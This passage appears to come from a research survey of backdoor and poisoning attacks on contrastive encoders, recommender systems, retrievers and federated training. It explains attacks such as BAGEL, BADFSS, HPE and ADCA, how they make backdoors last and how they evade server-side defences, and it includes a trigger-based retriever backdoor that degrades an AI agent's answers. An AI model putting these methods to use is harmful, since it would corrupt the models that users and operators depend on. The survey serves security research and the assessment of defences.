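Both remedies could help a backdoor attacker, though nobody seems to have tested this. Images with the same trigger look like false negatives when judged by similarity. Carlini and Terzis measured an average similarity of 0.78 between triggered images, which is above Gupta and colleagues' final threshold. A similarity filter might therefore remove the triggered negatives and leave the ordinary ones. Long and colleagues' experiment shows how much removing such negatives can matter when the remaining ones are hard. Treating the suspected false negatives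 as positives could be worse, because training would then pull triggered images together.

An attacker might instead try to damage the encoder by filling batches with false negatives, but an experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests a limit to how much damage this would do. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among six devices and trained a separate SimCLR encoder on each. Two devices held images of only one class, so all their negatives were false. Linear classifiers on those two encoders still reached 60.4% and 62.4% accuracy, compared with an average of 72.8% when the devices had similar mixtures of classes. Part of the drop probably comes from the lack of variety in the images rather than the false negatives.

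### When repulsion helps to promote a product

A backdoor attacker wants triggered items close together, while someone promoting a product wants it close to as many customers as possible. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, found that repulsion helps with promotion.

A recommender system gives every user and item a vector and recommends the items whose vectors best match the user's. Ordinary training pulls users towards items they have chosen. Many users have chosen the popular items, so users and popular items gather in the same region, far from unpopular items. Many newer systems add InfoNCE as a second loss. It pushes all users and items away from each other, which breaks up the cluster and brings unpopular items closer to more users. Developers want this effect because it gives less popular items a chance,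 but it also helps a seller trying to promote one of them.

Wang and colleagues added one fake user for every 100 genuine users, each no more active than an average user. The table shows how often the promoted items appeared in users' lists of 50 recommendations on two ratings datasets. LightGCN is the ordinary system, and the others add a contrastive loss to it. In the first attack, the fake users chose items at random. CLeaR is Wang and colleagues' own attack.

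| System | DouBan: random attack | DouBan: CLeaR | Epinions: random attack | Epinions: CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.10% | 0.23% | 0.42% | 0.95% |
| SSL4Rec | 0.19% | 1.81% | 0.82% | 5.56% |
| SGL | 0.38% | 1.01% | 1.51% | 4.15% |
| SimGCL | 0.58% | 1.59% | 1.17% | 3.42% |
| XSimGCL | 0.59% | 1.00% | 1.61% | 4.70% |

The contrastive systems were more vulnerable to both attacks on both datasets. The promoted items almost never appeared without an attack, so the attacks had an effect even though the rates are low.

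CLeaR chooses the fake users' activity to raise the promoted items above the last item in each user's list and to spread all the vectors out even further. Wang and colleagues measure the spread by singular values, which describe how much the vectors extend in each independent direction. Similar values mean that the vectors fill the space more evenly, while one value much larger than the rest means that they lie mostly along one line.

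They connect this to InfoNCE through an upper limit on the loss:

$$L < N\,(P + \log N) - \sum_i p_i$$

N is the number of users and items. Each p is the product of two matching singular values, one from each augmented version of the data, and P is the largest of these products. The limit falls when the largest product shrinks and the sum of all the products grows, so flatter singular values lower it. A loss can be low while its upper limit is high, so minimising the loss doesn't necessarily minimise this limit, though Wang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Their measurements are better evidence of a connection between the loss and flatter singular values, because the contrastive systems had flatter singular values than LightGCN.

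Both aims contributed to the results. With XSimGCL on Epinions, spreading the vectors alone gave a rate of 2.45%, raising the promoted items alone gave 3.01%, and doing both gave 4.70%. These figures assume an attacker with full access to the recommendation model. The attack was weaker when Wang and colleagues used a stand-in model. CLeaR also beat the other attacks on LightGCN in most tests, so spreading vectors is also useful against non-contrastive systems.

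### Has anyone attacked the choice of negatives itself?

*FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) chooses which items repel each other, whereas CLeaR exploits repulsion without choosing the items. The attacker controls some participants in a federated recommender system, where each user's device picks its own training examples, so the attacker also controls those devices' choice of negatives.

An honest device uses items that its user chose as positives and random other items as negatives. A malicious device finds the items that best match its user's vector and uses them as negatives. It also replaces the positives with the items that match worst. The aim is to make recommendations worse for everyone. The loss here is BPR, which compares one positive with one negative:

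$$L = -\log \sigma(\hat{y}_p - \hat{y}_n)$$

The push on the negative has strength σ(ŷₙ − ŷₚ), where ŷₚ and ŷₙ are the model's scores for the positive and the negative, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If an ordinary negative scores two points below the positive, the push is about 0.12. If a malicious device picks a negative that scores two points above the positive, the push is about 0.88. The malicious choice therefore makes the push about seven times as strong, although it can never exceed 1.

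When 5% of the devices were malicious, the share of users whose next choice appeared among the top five recommendations fell by 17% to 23% of its original value, across two models and two datasets. Swapping the positive and negative labels on the malicious devices reduced that share by only 3% to 6%, so choosing extreme items makes the attack much stronger. But Wu and colleagues always changed positives and negatives together, so the result doesn't show how much harm the negatives did. The attacker also needs a list of most of the items in the system.

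An attacker who supplies a finished retriever can also use negatives to suppress relevant passages. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, trained a retriever with an irrelevant passage as the positive whenever the query contained a trigger word. The passages that support the answer served as negatives for those queries, so training pushed them down the ranking. When an AI agent that searches repeatedly before answering used this retriever, the trigger lowered the F1 score of its answers, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 19 to 31 points. This attacker controls the whole training process, so the experiment gives little evidence about what control of the negatives alone would achieve.

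Long and colleagues' removal experiment gives a better idea of that, although they didn't present it as an attack. In the mixed setting, a data-only attacker reached an ASR of 10.33%. An attacker who could also keep poisoned passages out of the negatives would have reached 50.10%. An attacker who controls the order of the data, as in Shumailov and colleagues' attacks, might get a similar effect by keeping poisoned items in separate batches.

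No published attack appears to plant hard negatives in a training set, which makes the choice of negatives the least tested of the four attack surfaces. The closest work, such as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), adds passages to the collection that an already trained retriever searches, so the passages affect searches but not training.

Planting hard negatives looks possible in principle. BM25 automatically selects passages that resemble a query but don't contain the answer, so an outsider who can add text to the collection could write passages that it would probably select. Training would then push the query away from the planted passages and perhaps from genuine passages that resemble them. It is an open question whether a few planted passages could have this effect among 128 negatives, and whether the damage would last through training on correct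 pairs.

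## How does a malicious participant plant a backdoor in a federated encoder?

The malicious devices in *FedAttack* chose the negative samples. A malicious participant in federated contrastive training can also choose the images, augmentations, positive pairs and loss, because the training program runs on their own machine. They can then send the server any weights they like, but the server averages these with the weights from honest participants, which limits the malicious participant's influence.

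### One training round

Federated contrastive training lets a group of hospitals or phone owners train one encoder without handing over their images. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BAGEL*, describe a typical round:

1. The server picks K clients and sends them the current global encoder, G.
2. Each client trains this encoder on its own unlabelled images with a contrastive method such as SimCLR, which produces a local encoder, L.
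3. Each client sends back an update, δ = L − G, which is the change in every weight.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global encoder:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \eta\cdot\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_K}{K}$$

Here δ₁ to δ_K are the clients' updates and η is a learning rate that the server sets. Many servers weight the average so that clients with more images count for more.

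A malicious client receives the global encoder in every round it joins, so it can fit its attack to the exact weights that the honest clients are training. Someone who posts poisoned images online doesn't have those weights. But the malicious client can't see the honest clients' images or updates, change the server's averaging rule or take part in training the downstream classifiers.

### How much does averaging weaken an attack?

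With ten clients and a server learning rate of 1, the server adds a tenth of each client's update to the global model. Suppose the backdoor requires one weight to rise by 0.5, and the nine honest clients don't change that weight. If the malicious client sends an update of 0.5, the global weight rises by only 0.05. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends 5, the global weight rises by the full 0.5.

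Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this scaling, known as model replacement, in work on supervised federated learning. Multiplying the update by K/η cancels the averaging. Scaling needs only one round, but the server may notice an update ten times as large as the rest.

A more patient attacker can send updates of ordinary size over many rounds. If a malicious client always returns an encoder with the full backdoor, and the honest clients still do not change the relevant weights, the global encoder moves a tenth of the remaining distance toward the backdoored encoder in each round. It covers about 65% of the original distance in ten rounds and 96% in 30.

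But honest clients do disturb those weights. If each honest client moves them 5% of the way back to their clean values every round, the backdoor levels off at about 69% of its full strength. After the attacker leaves, it loses 5% of its remaining strength each round, so about 8% of that level is left after 50 rounds. If each honest client moves the weights back by 0.1% per round instead, the backdoor levels off at 99%, and about 90% of that remains 100 rounds after the attacker leaves.

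Real training is less regular than this, and the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't rise in proportion to any single weight. But the example shows why later attacks are designed to avoid conflict with honest training.

### Matching triggered images to one reference image

The first federated attack, BAGEL, adapted BadEncoder, which Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong published in 2022. A BadEncoder attacker, working alone, retrains a finished encoder. In BAGEL, each malicious client retrains the current global encoder in a similar way every round and sends the result to the server as its update.

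The malicious client starts with a copy of the global encoder G and trains it into a backdoored encoder L̃. For a single trigger e and a single reference image a, the loss has three terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(\tilde L(x\oplus e),\ \tilde L(a)\big)\\
L_2 &= -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(G(a),\ \tilde L(a)\big)\\
L_3 &= -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(G(x),\ \tilde L(x)\big)
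\end{aligned}
$$

D is the attacker's own set of images, x⊕e is an image with the trigger, and sim is cosine similarity. The client minimises the sum of the three terms, which have equal weight by default.

If the reference image shows a truck, the first term pulls the features of every triggered image towards the truck's features. The second term keeps the truck's features unchanged. Without it, the encoder could lower the first term by moving the truck's features towards those of the triggered images, and a classifier trained on ordinary trucks might then recognise neither as a truck. The third term keeps the features of clean images unchanged, which preserves accuracy on them.

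At the start, the two encoders are identical, so the second and third terms are both −1. If triggered images have an average similarity of 0.1 to the truck, the total is −2.1. The lowest possible total is −3, and only the first term can still decrease. The other two only penalize changes that would do visible damage.

Because this loss uses no negatives and doesn't depend on where a random crop falls, the malicious client avoids most of the obstacles that a data-only attacker faces.

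Huang and colleagues tested the attack with clients that trained on STL10 photographs. They then built classifiers for CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The target classes were trucks, the digit one and the yield sign, and each had one carefully chosen reference image.

Every attack round included three malicious clients and seven honest ones. In one version of the attack, all three malicious clients pursued all three targets, while in the other, each had its own target. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) when all clients had similar mixtures of images.

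| Downstream task | No attack | Shared targets | One target per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.58% | 93.28% | 96.05% |
| House numbers | 30.87% | 78.49% | 90.44% |
| Traffic signs | 18.01% | 95.54% | 95.77% |

Under attack, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a percentage point of the 77.1% measured without an attack. On house numbers, clean accuracy fell from 61.3% to about 57%.

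Three attackers with one target each promote each backdoor about as strongly as three attackers who all share the same three targets. With separate targets, only one update in ten contains any given backdoor, compared with three in ten when targets are shared. But a client with three targets averages the first term of its loss over all of them, so each target gets about a third of the weight, and three such clients together match one client with a single target. Separate targets may do slightly better because each client has to fit only one new behaviour into its encoder.

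Two other choices in the design probably helped the attackers. They trained for ten local epochs per round while the honest clients trained for one, and longer training usually moves the weights further. A malicious update could therefore have more than its nominal one-tenth influence on the average. The honest clients had also trained the encoder for 200 rounds before the attack, so their updates may have been small by then. Huang and colleagues did not test either choice separately.

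In the main test, the attackers' images came from the same dataset as the honest clients' images. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who had images from a different dataset, while the honest clients had CIFAR-10. When the attackers used a set of animal photographs, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 46.7% for shared targets and 63.2% for separate ones. When they used a lower-resolution copy of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images, it was 92.2% and 95.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large collection is more likely to include images similar to those of the honest clients. On house numbers and traffic signs, the ASR was at least 86% in every case.

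The backdoor also fades when the attackers are absent. In another test, they joined once every 100 rounds and multiplied their updates by 100. The ASR jumped in each attack round, then gradually fell until the next one. According to Huang and colleagues, attackers who don't scale their updates must take part round after round, or the global encoder quickly loses the backdoor.

### Keeping the malicious update compatible with the others

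A backdoored encoder can conflict with the honest encoders when they are averaged. *BADFSS* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) measured this with five clients, one of them malicious, using CIFAR-10 to train both the encoder and the downstream classifier. The BadEncoder attack reached a success rate of only 60.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.5%.

This is far below BAGEL's 96%, even though BAGEL uses nearly the same loss and each of its attackers had a tenth of the weight rather than a fifth. The longer local training and the already trained encoder may explain much of the gap, but the two experiments also used different networks, contrastive methods and datasets.

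Supervised backdoor attacks damaged the encoder even more. When Zhang and colleagues tried four of them in the same kind of federation, clean accuracy dropped to between 55% and 62%.

Their own attack, BADFSS, has two stages. In the first, the attacker groups some of its images by class and adds a trigger to images of the target class. It needs to know only which images belong together, not what the classes are called. It then adds a supervised contrastive loss, which is a form of InfoNCE with several positives for each image:

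$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{s_{ia}/\tau}}$$

P(i) contains every other view in the batch from the same class as view i, and s is the similarity between two views. In ordinary contrastive training, an image of a horse with the trigger has only its own second view as a positive. Here, its positives are all the other horse views in the batch, so training directly links the trigger to the whole class.

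The malicious client also changes its augmentation code so that the trigger appears in only one of an image's two views. The same restriction made Saha and colleagues' data-only patch attack much weaker, but it probably matters less in BADFSS because the extra positives already connect the trigger to the target class.

The second stage is attention alignment. For each layer, the attacker squares the activations and averages them over the layer's channels, which gives a map of the parts of the image that affect the layer most. The attacker then saves a copy of the backdoored encoder and trains the original further, so that its maps match the global encoder's on clean images. During this training, the attacker also makes its maps for triggered images match the saved copy's, to protect the backdoor.

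| Dataset | ASR without / with alignment | Clean accuracy without / with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% / 96.1% | 74.0% / 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 81.8% / 90.4% | 74.0% / 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.1% / 90.9% | 38.6% / 46.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.0% / 85.1% | 23.0% / 23.1% |

Alignment improved other attacks too. On CIFAR-10, it raised BadEncoder's ASR from 60.4% to 78.9% and CorruptEncoder's from 49.2% to 77.2%.

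Zhang and colleagues say that alignment increases the malicious encoder's weight in the global one, but plain averaging doesn't weight updates by how closely they resemble the others. Alignment more likely helps because an aligned update changes less of what the honest clients are learning, so their training has less to correct.

The same experiments show how well a participant would do by poisoning images but running the normal training program. Saha and colleagues' patch attack had an ASR of 31.5%, PoisonedEncoder 42.4% and CorruptEncoder 49.2%. Control over local training therefore gives the attacker a large advantage.

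### An invisible trigger

The 96.1% for BADFSS was measured with the encoder and classifier trained on the same dataset, which an attacker can't count on. In *IPBA*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested nine combinations in which the two datasets differed. BADFSS reached an attack success rate of 42% to 70%, while their own attack, IPBA, reached 93% to 99.9%.

BADFSS uses a visible patch, and IPBA replaces it with a barely visible change. As in single-party training, most invisible triggers fail because they resemble ordinary augmentations. In these tests, WaNet's ASR never exceeded 15.2%, and the ASR of IBA, an invisible trigger designed for supervised federated learning, ranged from 9% to 35%.

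Like INACTIVE, IPBA trains a small network to make a trigger that differs in colour from the augmentations and pulls images towards the target class. A malicious client can do this because it runs the training program and so knows the augmentations.

Wang and colleagues found that existing attacks put triggered images in a cluster of their own in feature space, far from clean images. IPBA's new part reduces this gap with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to coincide with another. The method projects both sets onto many random lines, because the distance is easy to calculate along a line, and averages the results. For example, if three clean images lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and three triggered ones at 1, 2 and 3, each triggered point has to move by 1.

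Wang and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time, using an encoder trained on STL10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10. The complete attack had a success rate of 99.9%. The rate fell to 42.3% without the colour difference and to 9.7%, about the level of chance, without the pull towards the target class. Removing the Wasserstein part reduced it only to 95.3% but made the trigger obvious. A standard measure of how similar two images look, on which identical images score 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.19.

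The clean accuracies suggest that individual runs vary by several points. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on house numbers was 63.5% without the attack and 71.0% with it, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor would raise accuracy.

### Making the backdoor last

*HPE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for participants who have few poisoned images and can't stay until training ends. The attack makes more use of each poisoned image by creating synthetic positives, which are feature vectors that the attacker calculates directly, without making new images.

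The malicious client sorts the vectors in MoCo's queue into clusters and finds the centre of each. It then moves the vector of a poisoned image towards a randomly chosen centre, stopping while the vector is still closest to the centre of its own cluster. The client uses the new vector as an extra positive.

For example, if vectors were directions on a circle, the poisoned image might point at 0°, with its own cluster centre at −10° and another centre at 50°. The boundary between the two clusters would be at 20°, so the vector could move up to 20° towards the second centre. By default, HPE picks a random point in the first 80% of that range, between 0° and 16°. The encoder therefore has to match the poisoned image to a spread of vectors in the target region instead of a single one.

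HPE also treats images with the same trigger as positives for each other. This counteracts the repulsion between poisoned images that can weaken a backdoor.

The attacker limits its changes to the weights in two ways, both meant to preserve the backdoor after averaging. It keeps the malicious encoder within a fixed distance of the global one, and it concentrates its changes on weights that clean training barely alters. To find those weights, the malicious client calculates gradients on clean data in each round it joins and keeps a running record of the smallest ones. In the earlier example, changing only these weights would be like reducing the honest clients' correction from 5% per round to 0.1%.

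The attack success rate was above 91% for all eight combinations of training and downstream data, with one malicious client among five. Wang and colleagues then removed the malicious client and let the honest ones continue training. For comparison, they ran an attack that Yuwen Qian and colleagues described in 2024.

| Time of test | HPE | Qian and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker leaves | 99.4% | 95.8% |
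| 50 rounds later | 98.3% | 82.9% |
| 100 rounds later | 96.1% | 58.7% |

HPE lost about three points in 100 rounds, so an attacker may not need to stay until training ends. But the paper never removes the weight limits, the synthetic positives or the same-trigger pairs one at a time, so it doesn't show which of them makes the backdoor last.

The HPE and IPBA papers also offer proofs that the global encoder still learns normally during an attack. HPE's proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, but neural networks have non-convex losses. Its bound on the average harm to honest training also contains a term that doesn't shrink as training continues, which the paper addresses with an informal argument. IPBA's proof assumes that the malicious update stays close to an honest one, which is much of what it needs to prove. Measured accuracy on clean data is better evidence, and it changed little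 in most tests.

### Dividing one trigger among several clients

The attacks described so far give every malicious client the complete trigger. *ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides one trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client a different piece. Each client trains on images that contain only its own piece, and the attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole trigger. Chulin Xie and colleagues introduced this idea for supervised federated learning in 2019, in an attack called DBA.

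ADCA also changes where the malicious clients begin each round. An honest client starts from the global encoder, in which averaging has already diluted the backdoor. The malicious clients instead keep a shared encoder of their own, θ̃, and update it using only their own changes:

$$\tilde\theta_{\text{new}} = \tilde\theta + \frac{\alpha_1\,\Delta\theta_1 + \dots + \alpha_M\,\Delta\theta_M}{\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M}$$

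M is the number of malicious clients, Δθⱼ is the update from client j, and αⱼ is a score based on how that update relates to the other malicious updates and the global encoder. If three clients have scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, their updates get weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This average excludes the honest clients, so they can't dilute the shared encoder, but the server still dilutes the updates that the malicious clients send to it.

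The main experiment had 25 clients, five of them malicious, and the server picked ten at random in each round. ADCA reached an attack success rate of 85.6% to 96.6% over six combinations of training and downstream data, compared with 56.3% to 65.3% for DBA. The reported 40.23-point lead over DBA compares results from two different combinations. On the same combination, the lead is 32.79 points.

The pieces of the trigger must also be fairly close together. When Wang and colleagues put them in the four corners of the image, the attack success rate clearly dropped. They attribute this to the fact that these networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels, which makes widely separated pieces harder to combine.

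It is less clear which of ADCA's two ideas matters more. In the results table, the divided trigger without the attention-weighted combination gave an ASR of 69.6%, and the weighted combination without the divided trigger gave 87.2%, but the paper's text reverses the two figures. If the table is right, cooperation between the malicious clients through the weighted combination contributes more than dividing the trigger.

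The BADFSS, IPBA, HPE and ADCA papers share an author, Jiale Zhang, so they don't provide four independent confirmations. For an encoder trained on STL10 and used with a traffic-sign classifier, HPE and ADCA both list an attack success rate of 65.94% for BadEncoder and 60.28% for BADFSS. Yet HPE describes five clients that train with MoCo v2, while ADCA describes 25 that train with SimCLR. New runs in such different settings would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so the comparisons between attacks need an independent check.

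### How many malicious clients are realistic?

In most of these experiments, the attacker controls a large part of the federation and takes part all the time.

| Attack | Malicious clients in the main experiment | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 3 of the 10 in a round | All three in every attack round |
| BADFSS, IPBA and HPE | 1 of 5 | Every round |
| ADCA | 5 of 25 | Random, on average 2 of the 10 in a round |

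BAGEL's arrangement would be rare under random selection. If its three malicious clients belonged to a federation of 100 and the server picked ten at random each round, at least one of them would take part in about 27% of rounds, and all three in about one round in 1,350.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BADFSS in larger federations with a single malicious client. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 95.7% when five of 20 clients took part in each round, and 92.2% when eight of 80 did. But they arranged for the malicious client to take part in every round. Random selection would have picked it about once in four rounds with 20 clients and once in ten with 80. HPE's tests with ten and 25 clients also guaranteed one malicious client in each round.

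Separate tests show what happens when the attacker takes part less often. The table gives the ASR for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with five clients.

| Attacker takes part in | BADFSS | BADFSS with scaled updates | IPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 96.1% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Every 2nd round | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.9% |
| Every 4th round | 87.3% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| Every 8th round | 84.6% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
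| Every 16th round | 72.8% | 85.4% | 77.2% |

BADFSS trained for 100 rounds by default, so an attacker who joined every 16th round had only about six opportunities. An ASR of 72.8% is high for so few, but the attacker had a fifth of the weight in each of those rounds. In the federation of 80 clients, an attacker selected at random would take part in about one round in ten and have only an eighth of the weight. None of the experiments combines rare participation with a small weight.

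Whether a share of 20% is plausible depends on the federation. If five hospitals train an encoder together, an attacker who breaks into one of them controls a fifth of the clients and probably takes part in every round. In a federation of a million phones, the same share would require 200,000 compromised devices. A single malicious phone would have very little influence. If the server picked 1,000 phones per round, that phone would take part about once in 1,000 rounds and have a thousandth of the weight in that round's average.

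Zhang and colleagues worry about open federations because these systems admit huge numbers of users without strict checks and can't verify that a client has trained correctly. An attacker could therefore register many false clients, but would need a great many to match the proportions of malicious clients in these experiments. The largest federation in any of the five papers had 80 clients, all simulated by dividing a public dataset.

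ADCA depends less on regular participation. If five of 25 clients are malicious and ten are picked at random each round, about 94% of rounds would include at least one malicious client. When Wang and colleagues increased the federation to 80 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected 20 per round, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell only from 95.2% to 93.4%. However, the attackers must exchange their updates during training, and even in the larger federation they make up an eighth of all clients.

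### Does uneven data protect the encoder?

Participants in a real federation rarely have similar images. One hospital may treat mostly children, and one phone may contain mostly pictures of a dog. Researchers simulate this by splitting each class among the participants in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even the split is. When α is 10, participants have similar mixtures of classes, while at 0.1 most of a participant's images come from a few classes.

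The table shows results for encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The downstream classifier used the same dataset for BADFSS and STL10 for the others.

| Attack | ASR, even / uneven data | Clean accuracy, even / uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| BADFSS | 96.1% / 94.8% | 80.5% / 73.0% |
| IPBA | 96.1% / 90.8% | 72.8% / 66.2% |
| HPE | 99.4% / 94.8% | 77.4% / 67.5% |
| ADCA | 96.6% / 94.3% | 75.2% / 70.8% |

Uneven data offered little protection. It lowered the ASR by one to five points and generally lowered clean accuracy more. Most of that accuracy loss came from the uneven data rather than the attacks, because accuracy fell by a similar amount without an attack. In BAGEL's tests with separate targets, uneven data reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 91.2%. With more uneven data (α = 0.05), BADFSS still reached 90.1% and ADCA 91.4%.

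Uneven distribution of data across clients might restrict which targets an attacker can choose. BADFSS and HPE use the malicious client's own images of the target class, so a client with no pictures of trucks would have to find some elsewhere to target that class. BAGEL's attackers need only one suitable reference image for each target.

Honest contrastive training also copes fairly well with uneven data. When Shi and colleagues trained six encoders separately, going from nearly even to extremely uneven data reduced average accuracy by 6.1 points for SimCLR and by 34.9 points for supervised training. They suspect the reason is that contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore augmentations, which it can learn even when a client lacks some classes.

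This lets clients train for longer between rounds, which reduces communication. It could strengthen or weaken security, because a malicious client would have fewer opportunities to send updates, but honest clients would also have fewer to dilute the backdoor.

Shi and colleagues also propose a form of federated training in which clients send the server similarity tables instead of weights. Each client runs its encoder on the same public images and makes a table of how similar the encodings of every pair are. The server combines the tables and trains the global encoder to reproduce the result.

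A malicious client couldn't multiply its weights in this system. If none of the public images carried the trigger, its table also wouldn't directly show how its encoder represents triggered images. The attacks in this section would therefore probably fail in their present form. But a client could still send false similarities, for example to move images of one class towards those of another. Shi and colleagues did not test any attacks.

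## Can a backdoored encoder be detected or repaired?

A federated server receives an update from each client but does not have access to the images that produced it. It can analyze the updates or run each client's encoder on a few images of its own. Someone who trains an encoder on scraped data has all the images and can search them for poison. A user who downloads a trained encoder usually has only its weights and some images from their own task.

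### What a federated server can check

The simplest defence limits the size of each update. The server sets a maximum length C and shrinks any longer update δ to fit:

$$\delta_{\text{clipped}} = \delta\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)$$

The defense limits the length of each client's update by clipping it, then adds random noise to drown out small malicious changes. Suppose ten clients take part, honest updates have a length of about 1 and the limit is 1.5. If an attacker multiplies an update of length 1 by 100, the update moves the global encoder by 10 without clipping and by 0.15 with it. But if the attacker sends the same update without scaling it, clipping doesn't change it.

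Huang and colleagues tested clipping with noise against BAGEL. The defence stopped attackers who joined once every 100 rounds and scaled up their updates, but attackers who took part in every round with unscaled updates kept a high attack success rate.

FoolsGold compares clients' updates with each other. It assumes that clients under one attacker's control keep sending similar updates, while honest clients with different images do not. The server therefore gives less weight to clients whose updates closely match another client's. In a simplified version, a client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while the honest clients' highest similarity is 0.2. Each attacker gets a weight of 0.1 and each honest client 0.8, so the attackers' share of the average falls from 30% to about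 5%.

If the attackers' similarity were only 0.3, their share would still be about 27%. BAGEL's attackers can lower their similarity by choosing separate targets. FoolsGold kept the ASR low when they all had the same targets, but when each had its own target, the ASR rose slowly in the first few rounds and then reached a high level. FoolsGold could also penalise honest clients whose images are alike.

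Yuwen Qian and colleagues designed EmInspector for federated training without labels. It compares the encoders' outputs instead of their weights. The server runs every client's encoder on the same unlabelled images and measures how similar their features are. Backdoored encoders tend to produce similar features for the same image, so the server excludes clients whose features cluster.

The table shows the ASR that HPE (Wang and colleagues) and ADCA (Wang and colleagues) retained in tests against server-side defences. In each cell, the first figure is for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and the second for encoders trained on STL10.

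| Defence | What the server does | ASR, HPE | ASR, ADCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients with similar updates | 92.3% / 95.6% | Not tested |
| Krum | Keeps the update closest to most of the others | 95.3% / 93.6% | Not tested |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from its own trusted data | 98.3% / 93.9% | 93.1% / 92.4% |
| FLAME | Removes unusual updates, clips the rest and adds noise | 96.8% / 93.8% | 92.8% / 91.3% |
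| FLARE | Looks for encoders with unusual features | 96.7% / 94.7% | Not tested |
| EmInspector | Looks for encoders with suspiciously similar features | 94.4% / 92.2% | 51.4% / 50.4% |

HPE is a poor test of FoolsGold and EmInspector, because its default setting has one malicious client among five. Both defences look for clients that resemble each other, and a single attacker has no other malicious client to resemble. ADCA has five malicious clients that start each round from a shared encoder, so their encoders are probably more alike. This may be why EmInspector roughly halved ADCA's success rate, though about half of the triggered images were still classified as the target class.

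Krum's failure against HPE is more surprising. In its basic form, Krum keeps a single update per round and discards the others. For the backdoor to reach an ASR of 95.3%, the server must have kept the malicious update in at least some rounds, which means it looked more typical than the honest ones. HPE limits how far the malicious encoder can move from the global one, which probably helps.

The defences did little harm to HPE's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 77.4% without a defence and between 75.2% and 78.1% with one. When Wang and colleagues combined HPE with scaled updates, the ASR rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, and clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The developers of each attack ran these tests, so independent tests might give different results.

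These server-side checks also require access to each client's update. Some federations encrypt updates so that the server sees only their sum, which protects the clients' privacy but prevents the checks.

Decoupled contrastive learning, a defence from 2025, avoids this conflict because it runs on the clients. Each client first trains an extra model, stopping once it has learned the easiest patterns in the local data. In supervised training, these usually include any trigger. The client then trains its main model with a contrastive loss that pushes the main model's features away from the extra model's. It also gives more weight to images on which the extra model performs poorly.

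This defence could help an honest participant whose local data contains poison, but a malicious participant can skip it. It also needs labels and relies on the trigger being easier to learn than the rest of the image, and this difference in difficulty is much smaller in contrastive training.

### Why defences from supervised learning struggle

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, largely by the researchers who developed CTRL, argues that contrastive backdoors need different defences from supervised ones. A supervised model can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and the appearance of the target class from the clean ones, but a contrastive encoder has to learn both from the poisoned images. If the target class is dogs, for example, the trigger connects the poisoned images to each other, and the dogs in them connect the group to clean pictures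 of dogs.

This affects how quickly the encoder learns the poisoned images. In supervised training, the loss for images with a patch or a ripple fell to almost zero in the first few epochs, well before the loss for clean images did. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar rate.

It also affects where the poisoned images end up in feature space. The paper measures this with an entanglement ratio, which is the average share of a clean target-class image's nearest neighbours that belong to a given group:

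$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\text{neighbours of } x_i \text{ in group } c}{k}$$

Here m is the number of clean test images from the target class, and k is the number of neighbours examined for each. Each ordinary class is one group and the poisoned images are another, all of equal size. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, clean target-class images and poisoned images each made up about 31% of the neighbours. In supervised models, the poisoned images were no closer to the target class than other classes were.

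If the encoder needs both the trigger and the dog, a trigger that dominates the image should fail, as CTRL's ripple did when it was too strong. Large patches failed too. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a 5×5-pixel patch gave an ASR of 57.0%, while a 10×10 patch gave 0.1%. With MoCo, the ASR rose from 45.6% at 5×5 to 64.3% at 10×10, then fell to 0.8% at 20×20.

This argument applies to attacks that put the trigger on images of the target class. Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on unrelated images and worked better with larger triggers, so the balance between trigger and content probably matters less for that attack.

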